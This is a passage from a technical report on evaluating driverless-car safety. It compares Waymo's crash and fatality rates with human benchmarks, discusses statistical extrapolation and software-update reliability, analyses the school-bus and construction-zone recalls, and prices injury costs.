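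The judgement is subjective, but the researchers checked it against signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they rated as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

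| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result is almost useless as evidence because it rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The Poisson interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. For San Francisco, the interval for the reduction in crash rate runs from 4% to 58%.

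### Why the two comparisons differ

Much of the gap between the IIHS figure of 68% and Waymo's 82% arises because the IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property and Waymo's does not. When Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes with injuries, they found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's, although they handled unreported crashes differently.

The results for San Francisco are much further apart, with a reduction of 35% in one comparison and 90% in the other. California's police records are part of the reason. According to Waymo's release notes, these records systematically omit crashes that only damaged property. The IIHS data are consistent with this, because injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix. If the share in San Francisco were also 29%, the human crash rate there would be about 4.4 per million miles, and Waymo's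 would be 65% lower instead of 35%.

The human benchmark also depends heavily on the area chosen. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers in the dense parts of the city, where it operated.

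Waymo's benchmark matches its driving better but is harder for an outsider to judge, though Waymo publishes the miles and crashes for each map cell so that other researchers can check the calculation. Even a deliberately harsh comparison, using Waymo's own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure of 1.27 for human drivers, puts Waymo's rate 47% lower. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is clearly lower than that of human drivers, but how much lower is uncertain.

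### What neither comparison adjusts for

Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day, because the data on human mileage don't include it. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since crash rates are generally higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones.

Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a comparison. Infobae reports critics who say that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The benchmark does include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues stress that a crash rate below the benchmark doesn't by itself make a robotaxi "safe". But emergency braking can explain only a small part of the difference. According to figures Waymo cites, it prevents about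 half of the crashes where a car runs into the one ahead, and these are only about a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's largest gain is at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, had already found a reduction of 96% there, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

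Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. Nobody was hurt in 81% of the crashes with empty cars, compared with 55% of those with occupied ones. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as the others, there would have been about 40% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Driving empty improves safety, but that benefit isn't evidence of how well the software drives.

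### Operators that do not publish their mileage

Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a driverless crash rate only if the company volunteers its driverless mileage. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that does. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, and 10 involving cars from Zoox. Zoox's rate would be one crash per million miles if it had driven 10 million miles, but ten per million if it had driven only one million.

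Tesla has offered robotaxi rides in Austin since June 2025, but its crash reports also cannot show whether its robotaxis crash more or less often than human drivers or Waymo's cars. Mileage from Tesla's supervised Level 2 system is no substitute for robotaxi mileage, because the human driver may have prevented crashes that a driverless car would have had.

The mix of crash types can't substitute for crash rates either. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes and 17% of Waymo's, but a company's share of one type also rises when it has fewer crashes of other types. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, separately for driverless and supervised operation. They also ask for limits on redaction, since companies had blacked out part of nearly every crash description and all of some. In the IIHS press release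 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is not good enough for monitoring a large-scale expansion.

### Deaths so far

The federal reports contain no fatal crash of a Level 4 vehicle between July 2021 and December 2024. This is weak evidence that Level 4 vehicles have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo drove, and would have a 33% chance of having none.

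Waymo cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 2025. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January, when a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. In September, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then struck and killed him.

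Waymo's benchmark comparison classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence, provided that the Waymo car was hit and was not parked. Both crashes therefore belong among the three in the serious category. They would not count in an estimate of how often the automated driving system itself causes a death, because in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo. Uber's software did fail in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, but that crash appears in neither data set because a human operator sat behind the wheel and the reporting order did not yet exist.

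Waymo does not test deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low, and a rough calculation supports this. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two, a third as many, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer than human drivers to 21% more. The human rate also includes lorries and motorcycles, so it may be too high for a fair comparison with passenger cars. If Waymo's rate stayed at a third of this benchmark, the difference would become statistically significant at around 400 million miles. At its pace of 4 million miles a week, the fleet would reach that total early in 2027.

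The public record contains no deaths that the system caused, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.1 such deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million death-free miles from the earlier calculation, but comparing this bound with the human death rate would be unfair, because the human rate includes deaths in crashes that somebody else caused.

### Extrapolating with fixed ratios

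A quicker way to estimate the death rate is to start from more common crashes. In 1931, the American safety engineer H. W. Heinrich claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If driverless cars had a fixed ratio of this kind, a few months of minor crashes would be enough to calculate how often they kill:

> fatal crash rate = rate of milder crashes × (fatal crashes / milder crashes among human drivers)

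In the IIHS data, human drivers had one fatal crash for every 68 crashes with non-fatal injuries, and one for every 184 police-reported crashes of any kind. At the 184-to-1 ratio, the 64 crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles would correspond to 0.35 fatal crashes, or 0.7 per 100 million miles.

| Starting point | Waymo's reduction | Implied fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | 68% | 0.7 |
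| Crashes with injuries (IIHS) | 81% | 0.4 |
| Serious injuries or deaths (Waymo) | 95% | 0.1 |

The estimates differ by a factor of six because the method assumes that deaths fall by the same percentage as whichever type of crash it starts from. The lowest estimate, 0.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, also fits the record poorly, because at that rate the chance of two or more fatal crashes in Waymo's mileage would be about 4%.

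### Do mild and severe crashes have the same causes?

The ratio of severe to mild crashes can stay fixed only if whatever prevents mild crashes prevents the same share of severe ones. Waymo's data allow a partial test of this. About 5.7% of the injury crashes in the human benchmark were serious or fatal. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious or fatal. Only three were, and the chance of so few would be less than 1%. The simple ratio does not fit, though some of the difference may come from Waymo reporting very slight injuries more completely than people do.

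One reason is that Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Share of Waymo's | Share of the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 48% | 17% |
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 8% | 39% |
| Pedestrian | 4% | 9% |
| Single vehicle | 1% | 7% |

Rear-end crashes in city traffic are usually less severe than side impacts or collisions with pedestrians. An analyst can allow for this by calculating the ratio separately for each type:

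> expected fatal crashes = sum over all types of (injury crashes of that type × fatal crashes per injury crash of that type)

Within each crash type, the assumption fits the data better. Waymo's reduction in rear-end crashes is 48% for crashes with injuries and 41% for crashes with an airbag deployment. The corresponding figures are 96% and 95% at intersections, and 82% and 87% for vehicles travelling side by side. This is some evidence that a ratio calculated for each type can extend an estimate from injuries to airbag deployments. It does not show that the ratio holds for deaths, which are far rarer than either.

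Driverless cars may have fewer deaths per minor crash than human drivers do, because software that obeys the speed limit and never drinks removes some of the main causes of road deaths. Waymo says these causes include speeding, impaired or distracted driving and missing seat belts. Passengers still have to fasten their own seat belts, and at least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes. Waymo has also simulated how its system would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused all of these crashes, so the simulation could not reveal situations that people handle easily and the software does not.

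Learned perception can fail in such situations. A driver who notices a pedestrian late will usually brake at least a little, so human lapses produce many near misses and minor collisions for each death. A system that fails to detect the pedestrian at all may not brake before the impact. In the invented example for the risk formula, pedestrian crashes made up only 0.5% of the harmful failures. Fixing the software that causes the bumps in slow traffic would greatly improve that car's crash record without reducing the number of pedestrian crashes.

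### Near misses and extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a way to estimate rare events without a fixed ratio. Hydrologists use it with a few decades of records to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Traffic analysts measure how close each encounter came to a collision, then extrapolate from the closest ones to estimate how often collisions would occur.

A common measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Two seconds is comfortable, half a second is a near miss, and zero is a collision. The analyst chooses a threshold, such as one second, and looks only at encounters below it. Let y be how far an encounter falls below the threshold. If the threshold is strict enough, the theory predicts that these values approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

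> probability that an encounter falls more than y below the threshold = (1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the values spread, and ξ describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. For ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Setting y to one second gives the probability that a near miss is a collision, and multiplying this by the number of near misses per million miles gives the crash rate.

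Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 encounters below one second per million miles and that σ is 0.15 seconds.

| ξ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 59,000 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 in 790 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 165 | 6 |

Although near misses are common, the method needs many of them because a small change in ξ alters the crash rate by a factor of several hundred. With 1,000 near misses and a true ξ of zero, the margin of error for ξ is about ±0.06. Even if σ were known exactly, the estimated rate could then range from 0.2 to 3.7 crashes per million miles.

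Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They used post-encroachment times measured at intersections with traffic lights to estimate the number of right-angle collisions. At seven of twelve intersections, the estimate was within the statistical uncertainty of the recorded crash count. The researchers concluded that a precise estimate would take three to six weeks of observation, because their own shorter observation period produced widely varying estimates. These results are encouraging, but they concern human drivers and collisions of any severity.

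Estimating deaths also requires modeling collision speed, because a post-encroachment time of zero can mean a scratched bumper or a fatal impact. Fast collisions are only a small part of the data, so the extrapolation depends on two uncertain tails, one for post-encroachment time and one for speed.

The method also assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This assumption fits a car that usually brakes in time and sometimes brakes late, but not one that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian, because its ordinary near misses don't show how often that happens. Some undetected pedestrians will escape by luck, and those encounters would be the most valuable in the data, but the car won't record them as near misses if its own perception system measures the distances. Operators would need to find them independently, using roadside cameras or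 having the recordings reviewed by people or by a slower, more accurate detector.

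## Does the evidence still hold after a software update or on new roads?

Waymo drove its 271.3 million rider-only miles with many versions of its software, in five urban areas over several years. Pooling these miles into one failure rate assumes that the car and its driving conditions stayed the same throughout. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation when the changes are small, for instance if a simple safety subsystem without machine learning keeps the overall failure rate steady while the rest of the software changes. After a thorough retraining or a move to another country, they treat the failure rate as a new unknown.

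### What one version can show by itself

Waymo (2026) reports 4 million miles of driving a week. At that pace, a software version that stays in use for four weeks covers about 16 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the US average for human drivers.

Pooling miles from different software versions can hide a dangerous update. Suppose that all earlier versions were perfectly safe and the latest one causes 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human average. In its 16 million miles, the latest version would cause 1.6 deaths on average, so there is a 20% chance that it would cause none. In that case, the company would report no deaths in 271.3 million miles and calculate an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million, although the latest version's true rate is about nine times that.

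An increase in injury crashes after an update can be detected sooner than an increase in deaths, because injury crashes are more common. At Waymo's average rate, its cars have about 11 injury crashes in 16 million miles. If an update doubled the rate, they would have about 22 over the same distance, and a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the increase more than four times out of five. For deaths, the company has to rely on evidence from earlier versions.

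### What carries over from the old version

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much of the evidence about an old system an assessor can reuse for its replacement. It measures reliability as the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is a situation in which the system must act. The assessor states how good they believe the old system is and how confident they are that the new one is no worse. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs, as conservative Bayesian inference does for a single system.

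In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

| Demands on the new system, all without failure | Expected failure probability, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

Before any tests, the estimated failure probability comes mostly from the doubt about the new system, because a system that may be worse than the old one may fail every time. A few successes make that very unlikely. After that, the estimate stops falling at 0.1%, because the assessor has only claimed that the old system is no worse than this and the new one no worse than the old. To get below 0.1%, the assessor needs evidence that the old system may be much better. If they are also 50% sure that the old system never fails, 10,000 demands without failure reduce the estimate to about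 0.004%.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. If the old system was very bad, the new one may have improved only to mediocre, and testing takes much longer to expose a mediocre system than a very bad one. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 demands without failure is 2.6 failures per 100,000 demands, about three times the estimate from reusing the old distribution.

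Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cars. In their earlier example, developers who were 90% sure they had met their safety goal needed 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% probability that the car was at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose the old version has driven those miles and the company now releases a new one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
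|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | 10 months |

A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles to the required driving because the method must allow for the possibility that the old version was practically perfect and the new one is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. In that case, the old version's miles provide no evidence about the new one. With 80% confidence instead of 99%, the new version needs even more miles than the old one did from scratch, because the developers strongly believed that the old version met their safety goal but are less sure how the new one compares with it.

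The confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case of anyone quantifying it. They suggest that programmers who fix a bug are more likely to improve the software than to make it worse, which supports a figure above 50%. But even a more reliable component can make the whole system less safe if its specification does not match what the system needs. A company could estimate the confidence from its own history of updates. By the 3/n rule, 300 updates without a deterioration would support a figure of 99%, but at one update every four weeks this would take 23 years. The company would also have to know which updates had raised the death rate, and it cannot measure this.

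### From city streets to freeways

The same mathematics applies to an unchanged system in a new environment, if the assessor believes that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it.

This belief is hard to defend for a robotaxi that moves from city streets to freeways. If the car detects a row of cones across its lane 60 metres ahead and takes 0.3 seconds to react, it can stop from 50 km/h by braking gently, at 1.7 m/s². From 105 km/h, it must brake at 8.3 m/s², which is close to the limit of its brakes on a dry road. A detector that is good enough for the city can therefore be inadequate on the freeway, even if it detects objects just as well there.

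Waymo started offering freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison with human drivers does not show how safe these rides are.

### Regression tests and staged release

In regression testing, developers rerun earlier tests on a new version to check that it still handles what the old version handled. If they run both versions through the same encounters, they can use a bound like the one for comparing a simulator with reality:

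> new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of encounters in which only the new version fails

As in that comparison, limiting the last term to one in a million requires 3 million representative encounters without such a case. Running that many would be impractical on the road but is possible in simulation. The bound does not cover anything missing from the simulator or the list of tests.

In a staged release, the company installs the new version on a small part of the fleet and monitors those cars before adding more. The table shows the chance of seeing a new fault at least once in a week for a fleet that drives 4 million miles in that time.

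| Share of fleet | Miles in a week | Fault appears once per 10,000 miles | Once per million miles | Once per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 98% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 400,000 | Almost 100% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 4 million | Almost 100% | 98% | 4% |

A staged release, which updates a small part of the fleet first, limits how many people a common fault can endanger before the company notices it. A fault that appears once per million miles will usually go unnoticed at that stage and reach the whole fleet. The small fleet also has to encounter the relevant situations, and a trial during the school holidays would include hardly any school buses.

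### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in a filing that the regulator, NHTSA, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features had caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus and drove it on to clear the way.

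The release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. The weeks of more limited use had apparently not revealed the fault. Waymo's engineers identified it in October while investigating why such events had become more frequent. The problem was public by then, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November and in December decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

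Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more school bus violations after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the correction. But according to the district, quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), there had been a 20th citation by 1 December, after the update was complete. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and says Waymo refused. Asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its low overall rate of injury crashes.

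At least one later case was different. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that there was no crash.

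In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. Most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update. The update may still have corrected the original fault. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months, so there was far more time for incidents afterwards, and some of those may have had other causes. The query was still open at the start of December.

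Waymo responded that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and Waymo did not say how many stopped buses its cars had encountered. A citation also requires somebody to notice the violation and report it, and the first known case did not lead to a citation.

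### The construction-zone recall

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow down if the car might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report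 26E035* (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV stressed that the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will consider lifting the ban.

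Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It did not say how long the suspension would last, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

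These reports describe 16 cars entering construction zones, but on only four days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 16 incursions should not be counted as independent events. For the same reason, months without an incident may only mean that no car encountered a difficult closure. Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for 19 weeks when the three cars entered the zone near Burlingame.

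### Was it perception or planning?

The public explanations only partly separate perception failures from failures later in the chain. For comparison, the table includes another recall, over flooded roads, which Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| Events | Public explanation | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The car wrongly concluded that it was blocking the bus | Prediction and planning |
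| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | A remote assistant gave the wrong answer | Remote assistance, at least in part |
| Phoenix closures, April 2026 | The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs | Probably perception |
| Bay Area closures, May 2026 | Wrong priorities "and/or" failure to recognise the zone | Planning, perception or both |
| Flooded roads, spring 2026 | The car detected water but might only slow down | Planning |
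| California freeways, November 2026 | None published | Unknown |

Apart from the NTSB's account of the Austin case, these explanations come from Waymo. In the construction-zone report, Waymo left the cause field blank. The phrase "and/or" could mean that some cars saw the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, while others did not recognise the zone at all. The correction addressed both possibilities, so it does not show the cause either.

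As in Tempe, a test of perception alone would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because the car had recognised the bus well enough to stop for it.

### Why the crash record can miss a recurring hazard

Neither recall report describes a collision, so these events barely affect Waymo's crash statistics. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling at the time of the ban.

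For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet illegally passes 100 stopped school buses a year and hits a child in one of every 1,000 such cases. This adds an average of 0.1 injury crashes a year, or one every ten years. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, it has about 140 a year, and nobody could detect the increase.

Waymo's overall record is therefore relevant to whether its cars cause less harm than human drivers, but it can't show whether they stop for school buses. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did in the Austin case, and Waymo's safety board considered the human rate before deciding on the recall. Comparing the two would require the number of violations per stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

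### Counting hazardous behaviour in service

An in-service safety indicator measures how often a car does something hazardous, whether or not anybody is hurt:

> indicator = number of hazardous responses / number of encounters in which the response was possible

The company calculates it separately for each software version and type of road and decides in advance which value will trigger an investigation or a restriction.

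| Situation | Hazardous response | Encounters to count | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus with stop arm out | Car passes or moves off too early | Stopped buses met | Cameras on the buses |
| Freeway construction | Car enters the closed lane | Closures met | Road authority's records and cameras |
| Police or fire vehicles at work | Car obstructs or passes them | Such vehicles met | Reports from the crews |

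Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passes an average of one. The company investigates whenever it counts five or more illegal passes in a week. If nothing has changed, a count that high occurs by chance about once in five years. If an update raises the average to ten a week, the company has a 97% chance of noticing in the first full week. If one in 1,000 illegal passes hit a child, the first collision at that higher rate would take about two years on average.

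The company can use the same count to test whether a correction worked. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is back to at most 1 in 5,000, the fleet has to encounter 15,000 stopped buses without a violation, which takes three weeks. Several months without a citation cannot replace this calculation unless the number of buses is also known. When events cluster, as when several cars enter the same construction zone, the company should count closures instead of cars.

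As with near misses, the count must not depend only on the car's own perception, because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone will not log the mistake. The bus cameras in Austin and the road authority's list of closures are independent of the car's perception.

When an indicator crosses its limit, the company can restrict the ODD before it understands the cause. After the flooding events, Waymo tightened the weather limits for its cars and updated their maps while it was still developing a permanent correction, as NHTSA noted when it acknowledged the recall. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction during school-bus hours. Such a restriction prevents the hazardous encounters, but it also stops the company from collecting evidence about them on the road. The company therefore has to test the correction on a closed track, in simulation or with a human driver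 before it lifts the restriction.

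## What does a failure cost, and how does the cost enter the estimate?

The risk formula weights each kind of failure by its average cost, because a simple count of crashes or hazardous responses would treat a scraped bumper the same as a death. To estimate that cost, analysts predict how badly a crash will injure people and then put a price on the injuries.

### From impact speed to injury

Whether a pedestrian survives depends heavily on the car's speed at impact. An injury risk function converts this speed into a probability of injury or death, usually with a logistic curve:

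> probability = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b × v))

Here v is the speed, and researchers choose a and b to fit crash records. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) cites a widely used version for pedestrian deaths, with a = 6.9 and b = 0.09 for speeds in km/h. That version comes from records of 2,127 pedestrians in German accidents between 1999 and 2007.

| Impact speed | a − b × v | Probability of death |
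|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 50 km/h | 2.4 | 8.3% |

A car that detects a pedestrian too late to stop, but slows from 50 to 30 km/h before the impact, reduces the pedestrian's risk of death by about 80%. For the Tempe crash, the same function of impact speed gives a risk of 22% at the actual 39 mph and 5% at the 27 mph that immediate braking would have achieved, although a crash count would record one collision at either speed.

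The curve applies only to adults struck by the front of a passenger car, and it reflects the cars on German roads two decades ago. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) adds that steering before the impact, not just speed, may affect how severely the pedestrian's head is injured.

Crash databases can also overstate how severe injuries usually are. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits a similar curve to German records, but it sorts crashes into slight injuries and severe or fatal ones, with no category for the unhurt. If 100 impacts at a certain speed left 40 people unhurt, 50 slightly injured and 10 severely injured, the risk of severe injury would be 10%, but an estimate based only on the injured would be 17%.

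For people inside a car, the usual measure of a collision's severity is Δv, the car's change in velocity during the collision. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) calls it the best measure available without sophisticated crash test equipment. Δv can be calculated from the conservation of momentum. If a two-tonne robotaxi hits a stationary one-tonne car at 30 km/h and the two move on together, their common speed is 20 km/h. The robotaxi's Δv is 10 km/h and the lighter car's is 20 km/h, so the people in the lighter car face the greater risk.

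Werling and colleagues combine the injury risks of both cars because their acceptance criterion counts every crash in which at least one person suffers an injury of a given severity. If the risk is 2% in one car and 5% in the other, the combined probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. A cost estimate instead adds the two risks to get an average of 0.07 injured people, because injuries to two people are a greater harm than an injury to one. For an empty robotaxi, only the people outside it count.

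### The price of an injury

The standard American figures come from a study for NHTSA by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*. They estimated what each injury costs over the victim's lifetime. They classified people by their worst injury on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical) for survivors. The table shows some of their averages, in thousands of 2019 dollars.

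| Outcome | Medical care | Lost paid and household work | Other economic costs | Lost quality of life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged vehicle, nobody hurt | 0 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Minor injury (MAIS 1) | 2 | 3 | 14 | 41 | 60 |
| Serious injury (MAIS 3) | 69 | 132 | 80 | 1,764 | 2,045 |
| Critical injury (MAIS 5) | 363 | 434 | 182 | 5,069 | 6,048 |
| Death | 17 | 1,378 | 211 | 9,652 | 11,258 |

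The other economic costs include property damage, legal fees, insurance administration and the traffic jams that crashes cause. Medical costs are a small part of every total, and they are lower for a death than for a critical injury because survivors may need care for decades.

Most of the total is lost quality of life, which has no market price. Economists derive a dollar value for it from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people pay to reduce a small risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

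Blincoe and colleagues used the government's 2019 value of a statistical life, $10.9 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026, gives a current value of $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The department also recommends repeating calculations with values 40% lower and 40% higher. For all American crashes in 2019, this gives a range of $869 billion to $1.76 trillion around the total harm estimate of $1.37 trillion.

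The choice of costs also affects which failures seem important. Crashes that only damage vehicles make up 30% of the economic costs, but only 7% of the total when lost quality of life is included. The share for deaths rises from 17% to 30%. A company that counts only repair bills, medical bills and lost work would therefore put too much effort into preventing crashes that injure no one.

### Expected cost per million miles

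The national totals give a rough cost per mile for human drivers. NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Crashes* reports 36,096 deaths in 2019 and 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, which implies 3.25 trillion miles driven. Dividing the $1.37 trillion by that distance gives $420,000 per million miles, or 42 cents per mile. About 10 cents of this is economic cost.

IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* still cites Blincoe and colleagues for the transport department's most recent estimate of economic costs, so the total has to be scaled up to reflect today's costs. Multiplying it by 14.2/10.9, the increase in the value of a statistical life, gives about $550,000 per million miles. This scaling is exact only for costs proportional to the value of a statistical life, which make up most of the total.

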